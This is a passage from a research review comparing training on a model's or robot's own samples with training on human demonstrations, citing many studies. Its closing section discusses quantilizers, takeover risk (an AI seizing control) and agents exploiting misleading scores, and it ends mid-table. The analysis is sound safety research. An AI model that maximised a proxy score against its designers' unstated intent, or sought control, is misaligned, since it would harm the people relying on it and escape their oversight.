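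A policy's own successes can still help it handle an unfamiliar setting if it sometimes succeeds there already. A tape-hanging policy trained on 50 demonstrations succeeded 27% of the time with a roll of tape of a different colour. Mirchandani and colleagues added 50 of its successes with the new roll to the training data, which raised that rate to 51% without lowering its success rate with the original roll. Autonomous collection therefore seems more useful in slightly unfamiliar settings than in repeating the same task, although someone has to arrange the new settings.

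Mirchandani and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of these experiments, which is that every policy learned one task from scratch. A policy trained on ten demonstrations has nothing else to draw on, whereas a language model has trained on a vast amount of text before it attempts a MATH problem. Its samples can therefore contain useful steps that are missing from the fine-tuning demonstrations.

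Human demonstrations also vary in quality, and the robot's attempts can help sort them. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, trained a policy on a mixed set of successful demonstrations, recorded which of its attempts succeeded, and trained a small classifier to tell successes from failures. They then used it to discard demonstrations that resembled the failures. On a simulated square-nut task that mixed human and scripted demonstrations, the original policy's average success rate was 79.9%. Adding its own successes to the training data raised this to 88.2%, and discarding the unreliable demonstrations raised it to 94.4%.

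On four real tasks, the same curation raised success rates by almost 30 points on average. For example, it removed demonstrations in which a person steering the robot picked up a marker pen by the edge of its cap. This grasp works for a person, but the policy could not copy it reliably. The policy's attempts were more useful here for judging the human data than as training data, and the method worked almost as well with fewer than 100 attempts.

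### Robots that gain more from experience

Research since 2024 has found ways to get much more from a robot's own attempts. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) reports that imitating a robot's filtered successes often improves the policy inefficiently or stalls early, and that using a learned estimate of how good each action is works significantly better. Such an estimate can distinguish good actions from bad ones within a single attempt, while an outcome filter gives every action in a successful attempt the same credit, including the mistakes, and discards whatever the robot did well before it failed.

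Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, built a system on this idea. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, started from a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. Their method, called RECAP, has three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. Sometimes a person takes over briefly to correct a mistake.
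2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail.
3. The policy trains on all the data, with each action labelled "positive" or "negative" according to whether it improved the prediction enough. When the robot is in use, the policy receives the "positive" label as part of its input and produces actions of that kind.

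Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take 40 more steps. If it predicts 20 more after ten steps, the robot is ten steps ahead of the original prediction, and the action probably gets a positive label. If it predicts 45 more, the robot is 15 steps behind, and the action gets a negative label even if the robot eventually folds the shirt. The actual threshold varies by task. Human corrections are always labeled positive.

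Training on the robot's experience more than doubled successes per hour for making espresso and for folding varied laundry, and it roughly halved the failure rate. In a T-shirt and shorts folding test that used no human corrections, two rounds of 300 attempts, shared among four robots, raised successes per hour by 50%. In another test, a policy often failed to fold a shirt with the collar facing up. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised its success rate to 97%. These gains are much larger than those Mirchandani and colleagues got from adding successful attempts.

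Speed is a large part of the gain. A policy that imitates people is unlikely to work faster than they do, and Amin and colleagues say that human corrections do not reliably improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. The robot's attempts include faster and slower ways to do the same task, and the value function can distinguish them. When Amin and colleagues gave the same data to a method that mostly ignores low-scoring actions, much as a filter does, the policy succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly.

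Still, the system depends on people at every stage. They provided demonstrations for the initial training and more for each task, judged the attempts, reset the scenes and made corrections. Amin and colleagues also did not test whether spending the same effort on further demonstrations would have helped more. Their results therefore show that a robot's experience helps when added to demonstrations, but not which of the two a developer should collect next.

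Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, used simulation to isolate the effect of the method. They started from an earlier Physical Intelligence model that could pick up household objects about 30% of the time, and trained it on up to 144 tasks using only its own attempts. One version imitated its successes. A second kept the policy unchanged, drew 32 candidate movements at each decision, and carried out the one a learned critic scored highest. A third trained the policy to produce movements the critic scored highly.

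All three improved on the training tasks. When training covered several tasks, selecting with the critic beat imitating successes by 15–21 points, and training against the critic beat it by 43–50 points. On objects that were not in the training tasks, training against the critic raised success by up to 39 points. Filtered self-training, which fine-tuned the whole model on its successes at 64 tasks, lowered success on those objects by 10.6 points despite its gains on familiar ones.

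After 2024, policies started from large pretrained models, and a learned critic or value function replaced the plain outcome filter. Pretraining probably matters a good deal, because Mirchandani and colleagues had already tried learning from failures with small policies and gained nothing. Coverage is still a limit. Korniak and colleagues chose tasks on which the starting policy already had some success, since a critic cannot learn what success requires from attempts that all fail.

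Reinforcement learning generalised better than SFT on expert demonstrations in at least one direct comparison, a 2025 study by Liu and others (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*) cited by Korniak and colleagues. This is evidence against a general preference for demonstrations in robotics, although it concerns reinforcement learning and not filtered self-training.

Another approach is to clean up successful attempts before imitating them. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, combined a language-model agent, which plans the task, with a learned policy that handles contact with objects. They did not imitate successful attempts directly, because an attempt can pass an outcome filter and still include retries and repeated small adjustments of the arm. A second agent marked the useful parts, and the system then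 repeated the task following only those. Retraining on the cleaner attempts cut the time per task by 37.5% without lowering the success rate.

Researchers have also reduced the practical obstacles to having robots practise on their own. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a real robot practised for six hours under the supervision of AI models, and 426 of its 456 attempts needed no human help. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, so somebody still had to be nearby. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) still lists human supervision and resets among the usual burdens of real attempts. Those burdens have eased since 2024, which weakens the practical argument for demonstrations more than it weakens the argument from coverage.

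### Worked solutions and official solutions

The value of human demonstrations for language models depends heavily on what people write down. *REL* (Simonds and Lau, 2024) compared two kinds of solution to AIME problems: official solutions, which go straight to the answer, and "worked solutions", which also include the search for an approach, the false starts and the checking.

To make the worked solutions, a mathematician talked through each problem aloud while software transcribed the speech. Simonds and Lau then had language models add more exploration and checking to the transcript, and people edited the result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on either the worked solutions or the official ones. The model solved 6.66% of the test problems before fine-tuning, 4–6% after training on up to 1,000 official solutions, and 18.89% after training on 100 worked solutions.

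The test was small, with 30 problems from the 2024 competition attempted three times each, so the model improved from two correct answers per run to between five and six. The worked solutions were also much longer, which may account for some of the gain, and they were not purely human. Simonds and Lau say the human part was essential because prompting alone produced only superficial imitations of reflection and backtracking. But they also found that leaving people's algebra mistakes in the solutions made the model worse, and they corrected those mistakes.

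Most of the human solutions that have been compared with model-written ones are closer to the official kind. The solutions in MATH and GSM8K explain an answer to a reader but leave out how anyone found it. When a model learns less from them than from its own attempts, part of the reason may be this omission rather than their human authorship. However, researchers who tried to teach Qwen2.5-32B long reasoning from human-written solutions failed even after several rounds of revision. Good worked solutions are evidently possible but hard to produce, and 100 of them is a very small dataset.

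### Reference solutions and self-generated questions

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that includes plain SFT on both kinds of data. The researchers gave two small Gemma 4 models only a list of topics, such as "Abstract Algebra", and the models wrote their own questions, reasoning and answers. The researchers had no known answers to check against, so they kept a question if the model reached the same answer both when solving it afresh and after rewording it. They dropped questions that the model already answered the same way every time.

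On-Policy Self-Training uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student sees only the question and writes a response. The teacher also sees a previously generated answer and its reasoning, and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's response. The student learns to match these probabilities instead of copying the generated answer. This is called self-distillation, and developers can also do it with reference solutions that people have curated.

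The table gives average scores on general knowledge, science and everyday reasoning. The columns where the models reasoned in writing before answering also include GSM8K.

| Training | Smaller model, no written reasoning (%) | Smaller model, written reasoning (%) | Larger model, no written reasoning (%) | Larger model, written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 58.4 | 46.1 | 71.3 |
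| SFT on self-generated data | 40.0 | 60.3 | 50.9 | 72.2 |
| SFT on curated questions and reference solutions | 43.8 | 62.2 | 52.3 | 74.2 |
| Self-distillation with self-generated data | 45.6 | 63.0 | 52.2 | 76.0 |
| Self-distillation with curated questions and reference solutions | 46.6 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 75.3 |

With plain SFT, the curated data gave higher scores in all four columns, by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The model's own solutions did better in the matched test on MATH, but that test used the same questions for both sources and a filter based on known answers. In this comparison, the questions differed as well as the solutions, and the filter checked only whether the model's answers agreed with each other, so a consistent mistake could pass.

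With self-distillation, neither source had a clear advantage. The curated data did one or two points better without written reasoning, and the self-generated data did slightly better with it. The main result, that a model trained without any human data can match one trained on human-curated solutions, therefore holds for self-distillation but not for plain SFT.

Sick and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong answers by turning off their filters and replacing some of the smaller model's generated answers with incorrect ones. When 75% were wrong, plain SFT left the model 4.4 points below its untrained score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, while self-distillation left it 3.3 points above. Without a reliable way to check answers, a developer who fine-tunes directly on a model's own answers therefore risks making it worse, and curated human solutions are the safer choice for capability.

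## Whether the gain comes from the filter, from familiarity or from quantity

Researchers have offered three explanations for why a model's own samples can train it well. The first is that the outcome filter removes wrong solutions, so the model learns from its successes. The second is familiarity. A model already assigns high probability to its own text, so learning that text takes smaller changes and disturbs its other abilities less. The third and simplest is quantity, because a model can write a hundred solutions in the time a person takes to write one.

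The three explanations predict different results. If the filter is responsible, loosening it should shrink the gain, and training on unfiltered samples should not improve the model. If familiarity is responsible, the model should improve more from solutions to which it assigns high probability than from equally correct solutions in unfamiliar wording, and one model's samples should help another model less. If quantity is responsible, the advantage should disappear when both training sets contain the same number of solutions.

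In the matched test, PaLM 2 did better after training on one of its own solutions per question than on one human solution, which suggests that quantity does not explain the whole gain. Removing wrong answers can explain why a model improves by training on its own samples, but not why those samples work better than human solutions, since the human solutions in MATH are also correct.

### A strict filter and a lenient one

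The best evidence that the gain comes from the filter is an experiment that changed the filter and kept almost everything else the same. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to write complete small video games from a one-paragraph brief. Each game has many files, and a syntax error in one script can stop the game from running. After fine-tuning on 111 reference projects, the model wrote games that launched without errors in 8.8% of attempts on four kinds of game not in its training data.

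The researchers then ran expert iteration with eight attempts at every training brief. They kept only the projects that launched cleanly and trained on these and the reference projects. The share of clean launches on the unfamiliar kinds of game rose to 13.6% after one round, 30.9% after two and 42.2% after three. Three repetitions with different random seeds showed much the same increase.

A comparison run repeated the first round with a lenient check that opened the project but tolerated syntax errors. This check accepted 887 of the model's 888 attempts, only 73 of which launched cleanly. As in the original round, training used 67 of the model's own projects, but this time 54 of them were broken. The new model's attempts launched cleanly 8.6% of the time, so the whole gain had disappeared.

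Quantity mattered much less. When Zhou and colleagues added 67 exact copies of reference projects instead of new ones, the rate fell to 5.6%. When they cut the model's own clean projects from 67 to 8, the rate still reached 11.3%, so an eighth of the data produced about half of the first round's gain.

The researchers then measured the effect of the filter more finely on programming problems from APPS. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the solutions, and hidden tests showed which were correct. They built training sets that each had 1,300 of these solutions to the same problems but differed in how many were correct.

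| Correct solutions in the training set (%) | Gain on new problems (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.39 |
| 87.5 | 6.32 |
| 75 | 5.37 |
| 50 | 3.59 |
| 25 | 1.89 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of correct solutions. If this relationship held down to zero, training on only wrong solutions would produce no gain. Another experiment supports this: training on 1,300 solutions that had valid syntax but each failed at least one hidden test changed accuracy by −0.10 points. The model wrote the wrong solutions as well as the right ones, so familiarity alone did not improve accuracy here.

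Accepting wrong solutions did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Replacing a quarter of the correct solutions with wrong ones lowered the score by 1.58 points. Discarding three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem, and filling the gaps from the remaining ones, caused no measurable loss. A developer can therefore use a filter that rejects many good solutions, provided it rarely accepts a bad one and every problem keeps some solutions.

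Raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.62 points when the filter required programs to pass every test, even though the training set stayed the same size. The extra attempts made no clear difference with a filter that accepted partly correct programs. More sampling seems to help by solving problems the model had not solved before, rather than by adding solutions to the same problems.

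These results are strong evidence that the filter is why self-training works. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare the model's solutions with an equal number of new human ones, so their experiments provide no evidence about why a model's solutions might be better than a person's.

By contrast, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) found little benefit from filtering the answers in OpenThoughts3, a large dataset for teaching models to reason. One possible reason is that a stronger model wrote these answers for a weaker one to learn from. The proportional rule from APPS implies that a filter helps most when the model writing the answers usually fails. If that model gets nine answers in ten right, removing the wrong ones adds only about a tenth of the total gain, and it also makes the dataset smaller.

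### Learning from unchecked samples

Research from Apple directly challenges the filter explanation. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 competition programming problems. They dropped empty answers and one-line stubs but never checked whether a program worked, then ran ordinary SFT on the rest. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from 42.4% to 55.3%. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points.

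SFT moves a model towards the distribution its targets come from, so training a model on samples from its own plain distribution should, on average, teach it nothing. Zhang and colleagues used two common settings, temperature and truncation, to alter the distribution they sampled from.

Temperature, written T, changes how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Values of T above 1 bring the probabilities closer together. Truncation discards unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the k most likely ones at each step.

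An invented example shows how the two together can change a model for the better. At one point in a program, the model could sensibly begin in three different ways, to which it gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. At another point only one token is right, and the model gives it 0.9. In both places, the last 0.1 goes in equal parts to 100 useless tokens. Now set T to 2 and keep only the three most likely tokens:

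- Where there were three good options, they now have probabilities of about 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and the useless tokens are gone.
- Where only one token was right, it now has a probability of about 0.94, and two surviving useless tokens have 0.03 each.

The same sampling settings made the model more varied at positions where it had several good choices, which Zhang and colleagues call forks, and more precise at positions where it had only one, which they call locks. Fine-tuning on the samples trains these new probabilities into the model, although it gets no information about which programs work.

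Their mathematical account splits the SFT loss on such samples into three parts, leaving out a constant:

loss = −log K + (1 − T)·H + T·D

K is the total probability the model gives to the tokens that survived truncation. H measures how evenly it spreads probability among them. D is the KL divergence between the distribution the samples came from and the trained model's own distribution at the same settings. Lowering the first part moves probability away from the tokens that truncation removed. When T is above 1, the factor (1 − T) is negative, so lowering the second part spreads probability more evenly among the surviving tokens. The third part starts at zero and grows if the model drifts, so it keeps the model close to its starting point. With T = 1 and no truncation, the first two parts disappear and the third is already at its minimum, so the model has nothing to learn, as expected from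 the simple argument.

Changing the temperature without training made little difference. Zhang and colleagues tried many temperatures on the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, and its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. They think this is because one temperature has to serve both forks and locks. Raising it adds useful variety at forks but brings back useless tokens at locks. Once training has suppressed those tokens, the model can run at a higher temperature with fewer mistakes. They explored the sampling settings on the same benchmark, so the measured gain may be too large, but it was still 8.5 points on an earlier and larger set of LiveCodeBench problems.

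One stress test used samples drawn at a temperature of 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. Training on this text still raised the score to 48.1%. Correct programs are very unlikely to have been the main source of that gain. Quantity can't explain it either, because there was only one sample per problem. Nor can familiarity in any simple sense, because the model would rarely write such text at lower temperatures.

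Differences in scale and sampling may explain why this result differs from the video-game experiment, where a nearly useless filter gave no gain. The video-game experiment used only 67 projects, while Zhang and colleagues used about 10,000 problems and searched for sampling settings that reshape the model well. It also matters whether a training set is unfiltered or deliberately wrong, because an unfiltered set keeps right and wrong answers in the proportions the model already produces. Sick and colleagues replaced most of a model's answers with incorrect ones, in effect filtering for failure, and plain SFT on that data made the model worse.

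The Apple result weakens the filter explanation but doesn't refute it. When a developer changes the sampling settings and also filters the samples, either step could improve the model, and the total gain over the original model doesn't reveal how much each contributed. Comparing filters under the same sampling settings, as was done on APPS, avoids this problem.

### Text the model already finds likely

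The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, found that two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, had much lower perplexity on answers written by language models than on human answers to the same questions. This held both for each model's own answers and for answers from other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

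Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned the small models on 1,000 answers from each source. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 41.3% before training, 43.4% after training on human solutions and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's. Training on algebra problems from MATH instead widened the gap. Human solutions cut Mistral-7B's GSM8K score to 26.4%, while GPT-4's solutions to the same problems raised it to 55.3%. The differences were smaller for Llama-2-13B, which scored one point higher on GSM8K after training on the human MATH solutions than after training on GPT-4's.

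GPT-4's solutions might be better simply because they explain more. To test this, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4 for more detail. Its ordinary answers to GSM8K averaged 180 tokens. Step-by-step answers of 283 tokens trained Mistral-7B slightly less well, giving 57.4%, and detailed expansions of the human solutions, at 315 tokens, gave 50.6%. Longer targets were therefore not better, which partly answers the objection about length in the PaLM 2 test. But GPT-4 is also far better at mathematics than Mistral-7B, and these comparisons can't fully separate the effect of familiar wording from that of clearer reasoning. They favour familiarity with model-written text in general, rather than with a model's own text.

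A more detailed account concerns single tokens. At each step, a model's prediction has an entropy, −Σ p·log p, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) singles out target tokens that have a low probability where the entropy is also low, which means the model strongly predicts something else. The paper calls these tokens "confident conflicts". In its illustration, the model predicts "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron".

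When a model puts most of its probability on one token and the training data contains another that it rates as very unlikely, fitting the data requires a large change to the model's weights. The same weights serve many other purposes, so a large change can damage unrelated abilities. An unlikely token does less harm where the model's probability is spread over many tokens, because training doesn't have to move as much probability away from any one of them. A model's own samples contain very few of these confident conflicts, since it rarely samples a token to which it gives almost no probability.

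Diao and colleagues tested this by excluding from the loss tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability, which almost eliminated the damage to general abilities. Their gentler full method multiplies each token's loss by the model's entropy at that point, scaled from 0 to 1. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 19,000 mathematics solutions. Ordinary SFT lowered its average on three general tests from 81.1% to 76.5%, while the weighted version lowered it only to 80.1%. The two versions scored almost the same in mathematics, 69.4% and 69.3%.

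This supports one half of the familiarity explanation, since reducing the influence of conflicting tokens protected old abilities but didn't make the model better at the new task. Leaving out the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy cut the mathematics score to 65.6%, so the model needs to learn from some of the tokens that contradict it. A larger Qwen model wrote the solutions in this experiment. The same reasoning applies to human text, which probably contains more such conflicts, but Diao and colleagues didn't measure that. They also point out that their method protects a model's confident mistakes along with its knowledge.

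Worked examples in a prompt offer another way to test familiarity, because they leave the model's weights unchanged and so cannot cause forgetting. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 solved problems before asking a new question. Examples that the model had written itself worked better than both the datasets' solutions and examples from a stronger model. Both results held even when every self-written example in a set had a wrong answer, which filtering does not easily explain.

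However, the more capable Qwen3-14B gained less from self-written examples than Qwen3-8B did. Chung and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can follow unfamiliar reasoning and benefit more from it. The evidence is limited because it covers only two models from one family and tests prompting rather than fine-tuning. If the pattern holds, familiarity should matter less for the large models of 2026 than for the small ones used in most of these experiments.

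### Own samples go out of date

If familiar text does little damage, SFT on a model's own correct answers should cause little forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested this with three kinds of training: SFT on correct answers the model had produced before training began, SFT on correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, and reinforcement learning on the model's latest answers.

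They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They then measured how far the model's average score fell on tasks they had not trained it on. The table shows this drop in points for two small models.

| Model and training task | SFT on own answers | SFT on Llama-3.3-70B's answers | Reinforcement learning |
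|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

The models' own answers caused less forgetting than the larger model's answers in three of the six cases and more in the other three. Reinforcement learning caused almost none. Filtered text that the model wrote itself still caused serious forgetting, which counts against the familiarity explanation. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model didn't learn the new task as well, even with more training.

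Chen and colleagues investigated which feature of reinforcement learning limits forgetting. Many versions penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, but removing this penalty changed little in most cases. They also tried REINFORCE, one of the oldest and simplest algorithms, on larger models. It learned the new tasks less well than a modern algorithm but mostly caused similarly little forgetting. With rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, REINFORCE amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just produced.

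The remaining difference is when the answers are sampled. In another experiment, the researchers sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the training questions, as in expert iteration. SFT on these answers matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers and caused little or no forgetting. Resampling keeps the training data close to what the model currently produces. It also avoids repeating the same solutions, and that repetition may have caused some of the harm.

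A simulation gives some intuition for why current samples are safer. It represents the model's outputs as a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training on fixed targets some distance away stretches the curve to cover them and takes probability from the old hump. Training on the model's current samples only raises or lowers probability where the curve already has some, so the new hump moves towards the target while the old one stays put. By the time the new hump fitted well, the old hump had lost 12% of its overlap with its original position under fixed targets, and almost none under current samples. The simulation applies better to outside text than to a model's own early samples, which start close to the curve.

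Distance from the starting model does not fully predict forgetting either. The correlation between the two was 0.52 across all of Chen and colleagues' runs. When they trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on MMLU, its own answers moved it about a third as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the larger model's answers did, yet caused slightly more forgetting. Familiar text therefore protects a model only if it is likely under the model's current version, and a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning provides such text only at the beginning.

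### Human content in the model's own words

If human demonstrations work less well because their wording is unfamiliar to the model, a developer could reword them while keeping the human's knowledge. Two methods from 2026 do this, and both also test the familiarity explanation.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation, as Sick and colleagues did, but the teacher is given a demonstration. The student trains only on text it has just generated, never on the demonstration itself. The method doesn't need an outcome filter, and it needs only one answer per question.

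The method relies on the teacher using the demonstration well while keeping its outputs similar to the original model's. On a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. The teacher's distribution was also closer to the original model's than an SFT-trained model's was, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats versus 1.26.

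Self-distillation did better than SFT on new tasks and caused far less forgetting. To test how well a model takes in new facts, the researchers trained it on natural disasters from 2025 and then asked it questions that depended on those events only indirectly. After self-distillation, it answered 98% correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. The difference was larger for a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, trained on medical questions with answers but no reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its answers by nearly a third, because the model learned to imitate the short answers. Self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7%.

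Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the rewording alone was enough. They had the teacher write full answers with the demonstration in view, then ran SFT on those answers. This worked better than SFT on the original demonstrations but worse than the full method. So familiar wording helped, and learning from the student's current answers helped further, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding about timing.

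The method depends on the model understanding the demonstration. On science questions, a 3B model did worse with it than with SFT, a 7B model did four points better, and a 14B model did seven points better. This is consistent with the shrinking advantage of self-written examples in prompts, because a model that follows other people's reasoning more easily has less need of its own examples and is also a better teacher. Training took about four times as long as SFT, and the student models sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text.

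Karan and colleagues leave SFT as it is and rework the solutions before training. Their procedure, simplified, is as follows:

1. The model reads an expert solution and writes its own version.
2. The procedure picks a random point in that version, keeps the text before it, and has the model rewrite the rest with the expert solution still in view.
3. It compares the two versions by how likely each is for the model without the expert solution, correcting for how readily the model writes each one with the solution in view. It tends to keep the more natural version.
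4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, building up the solution in sections.

In theory, each repetition brings the solutions closer to the model's own filtered distribution, or at least no further from it, even for problems the model can't solve alone.

The table compares accuracy on the new task after different kinds of training. The mathematics column uses the harder MATH problems and Qwen2.5-3B, while the other columns use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-5 wrote the chemistry solutions, and the mathematics and medical solutions came with their datasets.

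| Training | Mathematics (%) | Chemistry (%) | Medical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| SFT on the supplied solutions | 24.3 | 61.8 | 44.8 |
| SFT on a single rewrite | – | 61.3 | 45.7 |
| Self-distillation | 26.7 | 61.8 | 46.6 |
| SFT on reworked solutions | 49.5 | 66.0 | 45.8 |

In mathematics, SFT on the supplied solutions made the model worse, but SFT on reworked versions of them made it much better. The reworked solutions also gave a higher score than a standard form of reinforcement learning, at 45.7%. Self-distillation did badly here, as one would expect with a 3B model.

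Two further tests make this the best evidence for familiarity. As Karan and colleagues increased the number of rewriting steps for the chemistry solutions, the KL divergence from the model fell steadily and accuracy after training tended to rise. When they trained a Qwen model on solutions reworked to suit Olmo, a different model, it did much worse than with any of the other methods. Both sets of solutions carried the same expert content in a model's words, so the difference suggests that the benefit depends on closeness to the distribution of the particular model being trained, which Ren and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4 could not show.

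The evidence is less complete for mathematics, where Karan and colleagues report no result for a single rewrite. Some of the large gain there may come from the model spelling out steps that the original solutions skip. On the medical questions, the reworked solutions improved accuracy by only one point over the supplied ones, and self-distillation did slightly better. The benefit of reworking the medical solutions was almost entirely that the model lost less of its ability on other tests. Its average on five of them fell from 59.7% to 51.6%, whereas SFT on the supplied solutions lowered it to 35.3%.

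## The case for human demonstrations as the base distribution

The main reason to build a quantilizer's base distribution γ from human behaviour is that very few individual human actions have caused a catastrophe, even though people have traded, built things and run institutions for a very long time.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, take this argument furthest. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A program that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Training makes an imitator harder to tell apart from people, so better training should make such behaviour less likely, whereas better training of a maximiser also makes it better at finding harmful actions that score well.

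However, the record has no examples of what people do with the means to take total control, because nobody has ever had them. An imitator with ordinary human abilities would also lack those means, but a more capable agent might have them.

A base distribution drawn from human behaviour also gives little probability to bizarre plans. In an example from MIRI, a system with the goal of curing cancer could lower cancer rates by making some other terminal illness more common. People almost never propose this, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour would rarely choose it, however well it scored. An agent that accepts any plan above a threshold might well hand the whole task to a maximiser, since that could also score well, but a quantilizer would rarely do so if people rarely do.

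### Requirements that people demonstrate but don't state

People follow many rules that nobody writes into a score. A courier with orders to deliver parcels quickly still doesn't drive across gardens, and a record of the courier's routes contains that restraint. Carey built a formal model of this idea, which splits the performance of an action a into two parts:

performance(a) = U(a) + I(a)

U is the explicit reward, the score that designers give the agent. I is the implicit reward, which covers everything else they care about, and the agent doesn't know it. If the implicit reward could be anything, no strategy could guarantee good results. Carey therefore assumes that the demonstrations are "k-adequate", meaning that the average implicit reward of the demonstrators' actions is at least −k. When k is small, demonstrators do little that the designers would object to but forgot to penalise.

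Now suppose that the implicit reward never exceeds some ceiling c, so that hidden harms can be enormous but hidden benefits can't. A guarantee follows in four steps:

1. Call the distance from an action's implicit reward up to the ceiling, c − I(a), its shortfall. The shortfall is never negative.
2. The demonstrators' average shortfall is at most c + k, because their average implicit reward is at least −k.
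3. A quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the demonstrators do, so its average shortfall is at most (c + k)/q.
4. Its average implicit reward is therefore at least c − (c + k)/q.

With no hidden benefits, c is zero and the hidden loss is at most k/q, which is Taylor's original bound. For k = 1 and q = 0.1, the bound is 10. If actions can also have hidden benefits of up to 1, the bound rises to 19, because the benefits of the demonstrators' good actions may have offset more harm from their other actions in the average.

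The best strategy depends on what the implicit reward can be:

| Possible implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantilization | Average score of the top slice + c − (c + k)/q |
| At least −c | Optimisation or imitation, whichever gives more | Highest possible score − c, or demonstrators' average score − k |
| Unlimited in both directions | Imitation | Demonstrators' average score − k |

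Even in the first row, the best value of q may be 1, which is plain imitation. With k = 1 and no hidden benefits, moving from imitation to a 0.1-quantilizer can raise the hidden loss by as much as 9, so it improves the guarantee only if the average score rises by more than 9. Where scores hardly vary between demonstrators, selecting for high scores adds risk for almost no gain.

In the second row, the worst possible harm is limited. An optimiser that takes the highest-scoring action loses at most c, and an imitator loses at most k. If c is 5 and k is 1, optimisation has the better guarantee when the highest score beats the demonstrators' average by more than 4. A quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 never has a better guarantee than both.

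If hidden harms and benefits have no limits, only imitation keeps a guarantee. Harms and benefits that cancel out in the demonstrators' average may not cancel out for an agent that chooses differently.

The model also gives a reason to doubt a common way of combining imitation with optimisation, maximising a weighted sum of the score and a measure of similarity to the demonstrations. Such an agent usually settles on one best action. If actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, the demonstrators take that exact action with probability zero. That action could carry all the hidden harm without affecting the demonstrators' average, so the agent has no guarantee against harm, even in the case that suits quantilizers.

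Which row fits the real world? Carey's companion post, *When to use quantilization*, doubts that limits on harm are realistic, because an AI's actions could bring astronomical harms or benefits. For a fully general autonomous agent it recommends assuming no limits in either direction, which favours imitation. Quantilization may suit narrower tasks that meet four conditions:

- It is enough to do better than a human demonstrator by a small factor.
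- The score and the demonstrations together contain everything important.
- The agent doesn't make rare but enormous unseen benefits less frequent.
- The score rises steeply enough to justify departing from imitation.

The post leaves open whether any important task meets all four.

### Three games with misleading scores

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In each, the agent received a score that differed from what counted as good performance.

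| Task | Score given to the agent | True performance | Human trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far to the right the car is | Reaching the finish in as few steps as possible | 901 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | Forward lean at the ankle | Lasting longer and travelling further | 3,835 |
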